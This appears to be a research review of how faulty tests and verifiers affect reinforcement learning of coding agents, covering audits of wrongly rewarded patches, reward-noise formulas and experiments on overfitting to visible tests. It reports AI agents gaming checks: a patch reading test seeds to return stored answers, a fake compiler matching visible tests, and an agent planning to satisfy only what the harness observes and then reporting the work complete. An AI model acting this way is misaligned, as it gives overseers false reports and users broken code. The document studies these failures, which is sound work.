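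Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 projects, excluded patches identical to the reference fix, and obtained usable comparisons for 873 patches. Of these, 530 (60.7%) gave a different result from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the bug report describes.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches using written criteria, with access to the bug report, both patches and the probe results. It judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In one of the wrong patches, a software library loads only 400 of its 589 lexers, the components that split source code into its parts. In another, a login service no longer requires an encrypted connection.

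The harmless differences mostly involved the order of results, formatting or random numbers. In 15 cases the rewarded patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. A language model had written these reports, and they didn't quite match the reference fixes. An audit that treated every difference as an error would have counted these patches as wrong, even though they did what the task asked.

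Rajan repeated the procedure on the attempts behind R2EGym-32B, another open model, and on the Open-SWE-Traces sample. He also applied a similar check to patches from the five highest-scoring models with downloadable results on DeepSWE 1.1, a current benchmark. The table includes Wang and colleagues' estimate for comparison.

| Patches that had passed their tests | Number checked | Differ on any probed input | Differ on a case the task describes | Judged wrong |
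|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, training data | 873 | 60.7% | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym, training data | 485 | About 76% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, training data | 384 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, leaderboard | 1,344 | Not reported | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three tools | 877 | 29.6% | Not reported | 11.0% (estimate) |

### Why the figures are so far apart

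The attack results give the share of tasks that are hackable, while the training-data results give the share of patches that are wrong. A task counts as hackable if even one of several wrong patches passes its tests, so the first figure will normally be much higher than the second. The AtCoder audit has the same gap, between 70% of problems and 2.9% of submissions. The results also differ because an attacker searches for wrong code that passes, whereas the agents that produced the training data were mostly trying to solve the task. A low rate of wrong patches could therefore rise if training pushes the agent towards whatever the tests accept.

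The larger drop in the table, from patches that differ from the reference fix to patches that are wrong, depends on how a study decides that a difference makes a patch wrong. Reference fixes in R2E-Gym come from real projects and often include changes not requested in the bug report, so most patches differ from them, but very few of these differences are faults. In SWE-smith, the reference fix only has to undo one inserted bug, which leaves less room for valid alternatives.

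The number of DeepSWE patches counted as wrong depends heavily on the standard of proof. The probes found that 542 of the 1,344 patches (40.3%) differed on a requirement in the instructions. Two models screened these and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, judged 20 harmless and was unsure about the other 15. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. TestJack looked at different models and attempts, so the two audits aren't directly comparable. But its figure is close to Rajan's 40.3% before review, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether failing a generated test is enough to call a patch wrong.

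Rajan's figures for wrong patches are probably too low in one respect, because a probe with a dozen inputs can miss a fault. They also depend almost entirely on models, since Claude models wrote the probes and carried out every review. Rajan read the passing patches from the Sonnet 4 attack himself, but not the differing ones from Sonnet 5.5, and no person labelled any of the training data.

A second Claude model, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 SWE-smith patches were wrong and added 32 others. The rate is therefore 6.4% counting only the patches both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those either did. For 55 of the 60, Rajan also has a test that passes on the reference and fails on the rewarded patch, which shows that the two behave differently but not that the difference is a fault. The models' agreement is weaker evidence because they come from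 the same family and may misread a bug report in the same way.

Human labels would help, but they wouldn't settle every case. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide on two thirds of their differences, while the model reviewer was unsure about only 11% of the SWE-smith differences. Some of this gap is expected, because the model reviewed only differences on cases that the bug report describes, where the right answer is usually clearer. The model may also have given firm verdicts on patches that a careful person would have left open.

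## What training does with a wrong reward

If 10% of a verifier's verdicts are wrong, the agent may improve as usual but more slowly, or it may learn to write bad code that passes. The outcome depends largely on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the agent can learn, so the trained agent's error rate won't simply match the verifier's.

### The average reward

Let R be the reward that a program deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let a be the false-pass rate, the chance that wrong code passes, and b the false-rejection rate, the chance that correct code fails. Correct code then earns 1 − b on average, and wrong code earns a. One formula covers both cases:

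average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × R.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this formula as the starting point for correcting rewards. The first a makes no difference to training, because every rollout gets it and training only compares rollouts. Training depends instead on the factor 1 − a − b, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong code, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

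Suppose the oracle passes wrong code at rate a and fails correct code at rate b, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, correct code averages 0.8 and wrong code 0.1. The gap between them, J, is 0.7, so training still favours correct code, with 70% of the signal a perfect verifier would give. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, both average 0.3 and the reward doesn't distinguish them. If both rates are 0.6, correct code averages 0.4 and wrong code 0.6, so training favours wrong code, as it does whenever a + b exceeds 1.

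J has to be calculated separately for each task. In the batch of 222 verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote for VerifierBench, a third rejected everything, so their J was 0, while the rest had a J of about 0.89. The average acceptance and rejection rates for the batch give a J of 0.59, as if every verifier were moderately noisy.

### Comparing rollouts within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each reward with the group's average, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

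advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If three of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure −0.77. If only one passes, it gets 2.65 and each failure −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare pass more strongly, which is useful if the program is correct but harmful if the tests passed a wrong one.

If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is 0 (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), so a verifier that rejects everything gives no training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that some training methods discard groups with identical rewards.

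Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards doesn't change whether training favours correct or wrong code, but it does affect how much each kind of verifier error weakens that preference. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct code exceeds that of wrong code by J (the pass rate of correct code minus that of wrong code) divided by this standard deviation. If 10% of rollouts are correct, the difference is 3.33 with a perfect verifier. It falls to 2.29 if the verifier rejects half of the correct code, and to 1.01 if it instead passes half of the wrong code. J is 0.5 in both cases, but rewarding that much wrong code increases the standard deviation. On easy tasks, where 90% of rollouts are correct, the difference is 1.01 for the first verifier and 2.29 for the second.

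This may explain a result from Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, as Gupta and Joshi report it. With J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes. Even with clean rewards it scored only 20.8, so the tasks were hard for it.

### When errors only slow training down

Rad and colleagues also worked out what happens over a whole training run. If p is the share of the model's attempts at a task that are wrong, their simplest model gives its rate of change as

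dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, the wrong share shrinks towards nothing. If J is 0 it stays put, and if J is negative, wrong code takes over. As long as J stays positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which is the distinction in the paper's title.

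To test this, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards. As predicted, its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

However, "where it ends up" refers to the result of unlimited training. A model trained with noisy rewards can still be well behind when training stops, as the scores of 16.0 and 14.6 show. The model also has to solve the task occasionally at the start, because if p is exactly 1, training has no correct attempts to reinforce.

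The prediction also leaves out a common part of training. Many systems subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point, partly to keep training stable. A number called beta sets the size of the penalty. The best the model can then do is to produce each kind of output in proportion to

starting share × exp(average reward / beta).

Under this rule, training multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong code by exp(J/beta), and more training doesn't change the ratio further. If 30% of attempts are correct at the start and beta is 0.2, training with a perfect verifier raises that share to 98%, while training with a verifier that has a J of 0.5 raises it to 84%.

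### When the error rates change during training

So far a and b have been constants, but a rises during training even though the tests stay the same. The value of a is an average over all the wrong programs the model writes. Some of these programs always pass a fixed test suite and others never do, and training makes the ones that pass more common.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. At the start, the model produces three kinds of code:

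- **Correct code** is 30% of attempts and passes 70% of the time.
- **Special-cased code**, which handles the tested inputs but doesn't solve the task, is 5% of attempts and always passes.
- **Other wrong code** is the remaining 65% and never passes.

With beta at 0.2, the rule above gives correct code a weight of 0.30 × exp(0.7/0.2), or 9.93. Special-cased code gets 0.05 × exp(1/0.2), or 7.42, and other wrong code stays at 0.65. Dividing each weight by the total of 18.0 gives the shares in the second column. The third column gives the shares for a weaker penalty.

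| | At the start | Beta 0.2 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 30% | 55% | 23% |
| Special-cased code | 5% | 41% | 77% |
| Other wrong code | 65% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Attempts that pass | 26% | 80% | 93% |
| False-pass rate (a) | 7% | 92% | Over 99% |
| J | 0.63 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

A developer who audited this verifier before training would find a false-pass rate of 7% and a J of 0.63, and would expect training to work. It does work, up to a point, with the stronger penalty. With the weaker one, the share of correct code falls below where it started, even though the pass rate climbs to 93%, higher than with the stronger penalty.

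Special-cased code takes over in the example because it earns a reward of 1, while correct code is sometimes falsely rejected and earns 0.7. If correct code always passed, both would earn the same reward and training would not favor either. The ratio of correct to special-cased code would stay at its starting value of six to one, so special-cased code would level off at about 14%. This is another reason why an overly strict test isn't a safe choice.

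The example also assumes that the model can't predict which correct programs the tests will reject. This would hold if, for example, hidden tests required a helper function with a name the model wasn't given. If the tests always rejected the same recognisable 30% of correct programs, the model could learn to write correct programs that the tests accept. Correct code would then rise to about 80%, and special-cased code would stay near 19% at both values of beta. The result therefore depends on what the model can learn about the errors, as well as how many there are.

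### Experiments with randomly flipped results

Random errors in the reward are fairly harmless, at least on simple coding tasks. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. During training they flipped some results from pass to fail or the reverse, then scored the trained models on 90 other problems using the real test results.

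They flipped results in four patterns. The table shows scores at the last evaluation for a flip rate of 10%. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

| What each flip changes | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group of rollouts | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's result for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
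| One test's result for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping the rewards for a whole group of rollouts did almost no harm to either model. A flip exactly reverses the comparison between rollouts, so training reinforces the bad code in that group and discourages the good code. But at a flip rate of 10%, nine groups out of ten still train the model in the right direction, and the net signal is 80% of the original. This matches the formula, since a and b are both 0.1.

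The formula gives the same J for all four patterns, yet flips that affected a single rollout did more harm. One likely reason is that when all the rollouts in a group are correct, flipping only one result makes training push the model away from a correct program. Such a group should produce no update, and it still produces none if every result flips together. The differences are small, though, and several of the settings had only one or two training runs.

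Plesner and colleagues then raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. The average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean score at flip rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean score to 1.8 points better. At 40%, the average dropped substantially.

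Another experiment used unequal rates, with one random draw deciding whether all the passes in a group became failures and another deciding whether all the failures became passes. If neither change happens, passing rollouts still get a higher reward than failing ones. If both happen, the order reverses, and if only one does, every rollout gets the same reward. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1 for the two draws, the order is kept 63% of the time and reversed 3% of the time, and all rewards are equal the other 34%. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, so this experiment can't show whether false passes or false rejections are worse.

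A model-based verifier makes less regular errors. In two further runs, a language model read the code and predicted whether each test would pass, without running it. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.869, close to the clean score. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and fell back to 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers accepted over 90% of the correct results they saw, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The run with the smaller verifier resembles the illustration above, where the pass rate rises as the code gets worse. But there was only one run with each verifier, and Plesner and colleagues did not establish what the model had learned to do.

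The flipped results don't resemble a typical fault in a generated oracle. The experimenters chose new flips at random each time a problem came up, so the same program could fail once and pass the next time. A wrong expected output causes the same error every time, and the only wrong programs it favours are those that share its mistake. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show robustness to persistent errors.

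### Experiments with errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that depend on what the model writes. They used arithmetic rather than code because exact sums let them measure true accuracy at every step. The models had to add and subtract long decimals, and initially got about 20% right. The researchers then built specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier.

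Random errors mostly delayed learning, in line with Rad and colleagues' findings. Systematic false rejections had much the same effect. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, another open model, learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. After picking up these unwanted habits, both models learned the arithmetic.

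False passes that followed a pattern were worse, but not equally so. In one pair of runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi give the final scores:

- With a correct verifier, the model got 85.6% of the sums right.
- When "Certainly" always passed, it got 64.3% right. The model opened with "Certainly" and mostly still did the sum. But soon every rollout passed, so there was no signal left to improve on.
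- When "python" always passed, it got 0.6% right. The model wrote Python-like code, made up the output and stopped doing the arithmetic.

Most of the difference is explained by how often the model already produces the rewarded pattern and whether answers with that pattern tend to be better or worse than its other answers, which Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage. A pattern that goes with bad answers causes collapse if it is common. If it is rare, it tends to disappear before training can reinforce it, because the answers that contain it are seldom rewarded for being correct.

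Code that crashes on a missing signup date is more like "Certainly", since the rest of the program can still be right, while code that returns stored answers for the tested inputs is more like "python", because it replaces the solution. Nobody has checked whether this analogy holds for coding agents.

The false-pass rate before training did not reliably predict the outcome. In another experiment, accuracy levelled off early when the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, whether above or below it. A verifier that accepted close answers on only one side made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

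Wrong answers that come from the model itself are another persistent error, and probably the closest to a generated oracle that shares the agent's misreading. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang (2026) that replaced reference answers to maths problems with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The loss was gradual, but it began at a much lower error rate than the losses from whole-group flips.

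### A direct test with leaky coding tests

Only one of these experiments used the faults of a real test suite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems. One got its rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, which accepted a fair amount of wrong code. The other got its rewards from about 105 automatically generated tests per problem from MBPP+, an extended version of the dataset. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang registered the main comparison and the largest acceptable difference, 1.5 percentage points, before seeing any results.

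The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the larger test suite, it finished 0.20 points behind the other model. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, well inside the 1.5-point limit. Rajan's audit of training tasks made no claim about their effect on trained models, and Rajan cites this result as the available evidence on that question.

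Undeserved rewards had so little effect partly because they were less common than the raw figures suggest. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that about 48% were really wrong. The others had failed because of a faulty extra test, an invalid input, a difference in convention or a time limit.

But training didn't make such code more common. False passes made up about the same share of the rewards at the end as at the beginning, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. This is probably because, as in the illustration, training rewards a wrong program that passes no more than a correct one that passes. It favors wrong programs over correct ones only when a group contains no correct program or the tests reject every correct one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, all the passes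 were false, so training reinforced only wrong code, but false passes still didn't measurably increase.

Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and still found no increase in false passes. This evidence is fairly strong for one model, but for the other, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a four-point rise.

The 0.20-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of false passes. The larger test suite rejects some correct code, which may have reduced its advantage. On the other hand, Zhang scored both models with the same kind of tests as the larger suite, which should favour the model that trained on them.

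The result also can't be assumed to hold for large coding agents. MBPP problems require only short functions, and the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their incorrect programs were real attempts to solve the problem, and a scan found no signs of code written just to pass the tests. A stronger agent that can read a project's existing tests, run them and revise its code has far more ways to find out what passes.

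Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent contradictions in this literature come from comparing different kinds of errors. In their account, random errors mainly slow training down. Errors that the model can learn to trigger can make its performance level off or collapse, and persistent errors that it can't trigger do gradual or limited harm. These categories fit the experiments here reasonably well, but they are easier to apply afterwards than in advance. For example, Egashira and colleagues' one-sided verifier would have looked safer before training than the two-sided one. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and none trained an agent on long tasks like those SWE-Universe or Envs-FORGE supplies.

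### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, the formula for the average reward can be turned around. Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. Correct code passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 1, while wrong code averages 0, the same averages a perfect verifier would give. However, individual rewards become more extreme as J gets smaller, which makes training less stable.

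In GRPO, this correction has no effect if the developer applies it before normalising the rewards. It shifts all the rewards by the same amount and scales them by the same factor, and normalising undoes both changes. If three of eight rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1.29 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update, in place of the normalised ones.

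The second method needs only the false-rejection rate, b. It gives each passing rollout a weight of b and each failing one a weight of −(1 − b). If b is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which cancel out on average for correct code because it passes 80% of the time. Wrong code mostly fails, so its average weight is negative. As the model writes less of it, correct code takes up a larger share. To estimate b during training, the system uses a small language model to recheck a sample of rejected answers.

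Gupta and Joshi report that this second method raised one score on maths problems from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected reward. In Zhu and Kang's study, the method failed when the reference answers were wrong, even when given the true error rates.

A correction based on average rates could fail against special-cased code. In the invented example, the starting rates are about 0.07 and 0.3. After the first correction, correct code averages 1, but special-cased code gets 1.48 because it always passes, so the correction widens the difference between them. With beta at 0.2, the share of special-cased code would be about 64%, compared with 41% without any correction. A developer could keep updating the estimate of a, but the formula stops working once special-cased code spreads enough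 to turn J negative. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false passes that the model could learn to trigger.

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the wrong verifier with the correct one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to help a model that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing the collapse in the "python" runs required one step in two. Most of the models still learned the rewarded pattern, but combined it with right answers. For code, this approach would require a far more trustworthy check than the usual tests, and a developer who could run such a check on half of all training steps might prefer to use it on all of them.

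### Whether test-gaming spreads to other behaviour

A model rewarded for gaming tests might also start to behave badly elsewhere. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. According to Rajan's summary, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that reward hacking learned in real coding environments generalised to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers or users want. Rajan also cites *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which found that training on harmless examples of hacking led to misaligned behaviour.

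It's less clear whether ordinary false passes have this effect. Zhang points out that the wrong MBPP programs didn't involve the cheating that seems to matter in MacDiarmid and colleagues' result. A model rewarded for code that doesn't handle blank dates learns to write worse code, but not necessarily to cheat. Zhang's experiment didn't test for wider misbehaviour, so this is only a reasonable guess.

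Real training data contains both kinds of code. Most of the wrong patches that Rajan describes look like incomplete repairs, but one checks for the test's random seeds and returns answers from a prepared table.

Hacking can also pass from one model to another through training examples. Gupta and Joshi describe *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in which six models first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the recorded solutions, two also learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off. This result shows hacking carrying over to a later stage of training, but not spreading to unrelated behaviour.

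Removing the faulty reward may not be enough to undo what a model learned from it. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training with a correct reward reduced hacking to 3% of attempts, but the model kept the underlying ability.

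## How agents fit the tests instead of the task

An agent can overfit to tests without any training, by revising its code until the visible tests pass. Researchers measure this overfitting with held-out tests, a second set for the same task that the agent never sees and earns no reward for. If the code passes all 20 visible tests but only 12 of 20 held-out tests, the gap between the two pass rates is 40 percentage points.

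Some studies compare the share of tests passed, and others compare the share of programs that pass every test. For example, if each program passes all the visible tests and 95% of the held-out ones, the gap between visible and held-out results is 5 points by the first measure and 100 by the second.

The held-out tests also have to stick to behavior that the task description specifies. In a pilot with 20 short programming tasks, Sion and April found a gap on only one, where the held-out tests required a particular result for a negative number, a case the task description didn't cover. The fault was in the tests, and the agent's code may have been fine.

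### An old problem in program repair

Automated program repair had this problem before coding agents did. Repair tools such as GenProg try many small changes to a faulty program until its tests pass. Around 2015, several groups examined how the patches behaved beyond those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches and found some that passed every test but broke other functions. Other patches did not produce the right results even on the original tests, partly because some of the scripts that ran those tests checked very little.

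Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to repair small student programs and an independent set to judge the repairs. Better repair tests led to better results on the independent set. Both the machine-generated patches and those written by novice programmers overfitted.

Long and Rinard then examined all the patches that two repair tools could produce. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A tool that stopped at the first passing patch could therefore become less likely to find a correct one if it had more patches to choose from. The patches that language models propose are far more sensible, so this ratio doesn't apply to them. But any system that generates many candidates and keeps one that passes can end up with a wrong one in the same way.

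### Features that work separately but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, unfinished starter code and an average of 59 visible tests that check one feature at a time. An average of 93 held-out tests check the features in combination.

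For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so the held-out tests shouldn't add any requirements beyond the specification.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 trials with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode, using models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. Two of the program's three versions also used the visible test scores to select which draft to develop or keep.

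Nearly all the agents finished with near-perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. The average gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the outer program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and more rounds of revision didn't reliably help.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have parts that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into separate pieces.

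In a typical failure, an agent wrote separate code for each part of a database query. The code passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the part that grouped rows couldn't find the columns that the join added.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong for programs like this one. The held-out tests are both unseen and harder, so an agent might have failed them even if it had never run the visible tests. In a further experiment that also weakens their claim, Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points. The gap grew by 25 points for a C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks. If agents neglected combinations only because no visible test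 covered them, the extra tests should have helped more consistently.

A large visible suite can also omit a whole type of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler, under human supervision, that passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler tests, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible set and 83.3% of the held-out set. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite used in development contained only valid programs. Nobody had tuned the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, so the 14.5-point gap comes from what the development suite left out.

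Agents don't always show a large gap between visible and held-out test results. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services five times each from precise specifications, and all 15 programs passed every visible and held-out test. This fits the SpecBench results for small programs and strong models, but three services are too few to tell which of those conditions mattered.

### A working demo without a working library

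Held-out tests may miss overfitting if they examine the software in the same way as the visible ones. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a set of components for web pages, using the original code as the specification. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to deliver a reusable library for Angular, a different framework, so that other programmers could put the table into their own pages.

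A table component does nothing until a page displays it, so the 222 tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use the library. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

Ma and colleagues compared three conditions, with three runs each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot tool:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests, with an instruction to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
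- The agent could run the tests under looser instructions without that warning.

For the runs without access, Ma and colleagues wrote the demo pages themselves afterwards and scored the libraries on the same 222 tests.

They also checked whether the library itself handled four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table's last column shows how many of these were missing from the library or were reimplemented in the demo without using the library's version.

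| Model and condition | Tests passed out of 222, by run | Features missing or unused out of 4, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests as an aid | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, tests as an aid | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
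| GPT-5.5, looser instructions | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Eleven of the 12 runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the library lacked at least one feature or the demo bypassed it. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had delivered.

To confirm these findings, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, because the demo had its own copy. The same change to a Claude library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

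More tests on the same demo wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the demo worked. A held-out test would have had to build a new page from the library to reveal it.

Access to the tests improved the tested behaviour. Without it, the agents delivered real libraries that failed 33 to 74 of the tests. These agents wrote some tests of their own but never tried the table in a browser as a user would. But with access, even the Claude runs that kept the library intact left out other work. All three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files, while none of the six with access included either.

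The experiment covered one task, with three runs per condition, so it shows that capable agents can fail this way but not how often they do.

### Revising patches to pass generated tests

Bug reports rarely come with a test, so some repair systems have a language model write one, then revise the patch until the test passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

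1. One existing tool writes a patch, and another writes a test from the bug report and the old code.
2. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the model looks at the results and decides whether to change the patch or the test.
4. The system keeps the new version if it scores better on a formula that counts whether the test fails on the old code, whether it passes on the new code, and how many of the changed lines it runs. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 15 times.

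A patch counts as overfitted if it passes the generated test but fails the benchmark's official tests, which the system never sees.

| Patches that pass the generated test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: number | Share overfitted | GPT-4o: number | Share overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 229 | 21.8% | 176 | 33.0% |
| Only after revision, with the test visible | 22 | 63.6% | 22 | 59.1% |
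| Only after revision, with the test hidden | 18 | 72.2% | 17 | 70.6% |
| Only after revision, with the test and other clues hidden | 14 | 57.1% | 16 | 68.8% |

Revision helped Claude a little, despite the jump from 21.8% to 63.6%. The system revised patches only on tasks where the first attempt had failed, and those tasks were probably harder or had a faulty generated test. Of Claude's 22 newly passing patches, eight also passed the official tests. One of those eight had been correct before revision, and two correct patches on other tasks became wrong, so the net gain was five tasks.

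One of the overfitted patches was for a Django bug that caused JSON data to be displayed in Python's notation. The generated test checked only one valid value. The revised patch handled that value, but showed an empty field for any value it couldn't convert to JSON. The official tests require such values to appear in Python's notation.

Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model and told it only whether its patch had passed. They then also removed other clues, such as which line of code was probably at fault. Fewer patches passed, but most of the ones that passed were still wrong. The groups are too small to say which setting was best.

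Hiding the test has little effect partly because the system still keeps trying until a patch passes. It can find a patch that passes only because of what the test doesn't check, even if the model never reads the test. Most of the overfitting also happened before any revision. Of Claude's 64 overfitted patches, 50 passed the generated test at the first attempt, before the model had any feedback to exploit. In those 50, the patch and the test may have reflected the same misreading or missed the same cases.

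The models also rarely changed the test. In 18 of Claude's 22 successful revisions with the test visible, the model changed only the code, and in three it changed only the test. If a test was faulty, the model would therefore usually have changed the code to match the test's error. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate failures caused by weak patches from those caused by faulty generated tests, and some failures may also come from official tests that are too strict.

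Showing a model the official tests for a bug doesn't ensure a correct fix. When Ahmed and colleagues did this, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else that used to work. Claude solved only 14 more tasks than it had without seeing the tests.

### Incomplete, special-cased or gamed

A gap between visible and held-out test results doesn't show why the code failed. The simplest explanation is that the program is incomplete. For example, code that sorts customers by calendar date but crashes on a blank date has a real bug, though it would still sort a new list in which every customer has a date. The database with separate query features has the same kind of fault.

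Special-cased code works only for the tested inputs. One way to detect it is to change the names and dates in a visible test but keep the rule the same. If the code then fails, that suggests special-casing, because code that was merely incomplete would usually still pass. In one SpecBench run, Codex produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results for them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

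Deliberate gaming is harder to establish, because it depends on what the agent was trying to do as well as on the code. The agent's working record may show that it planned to avoid the task, altered the tests or described work it hadn't done. In *Building to the Test*, one GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and later reported that the library was complete. Ma and colleagues think such plans suggest the agent knowingly took a shortcut, but they say the final reports could mean it hadn't noticed what was missing.

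Codex wrote the fake compiler that returned stored results, but the outer program selected it as the final version because it had the highest visible score. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the SpecBench programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Features that didn't work together or missed edge cases were much more common.

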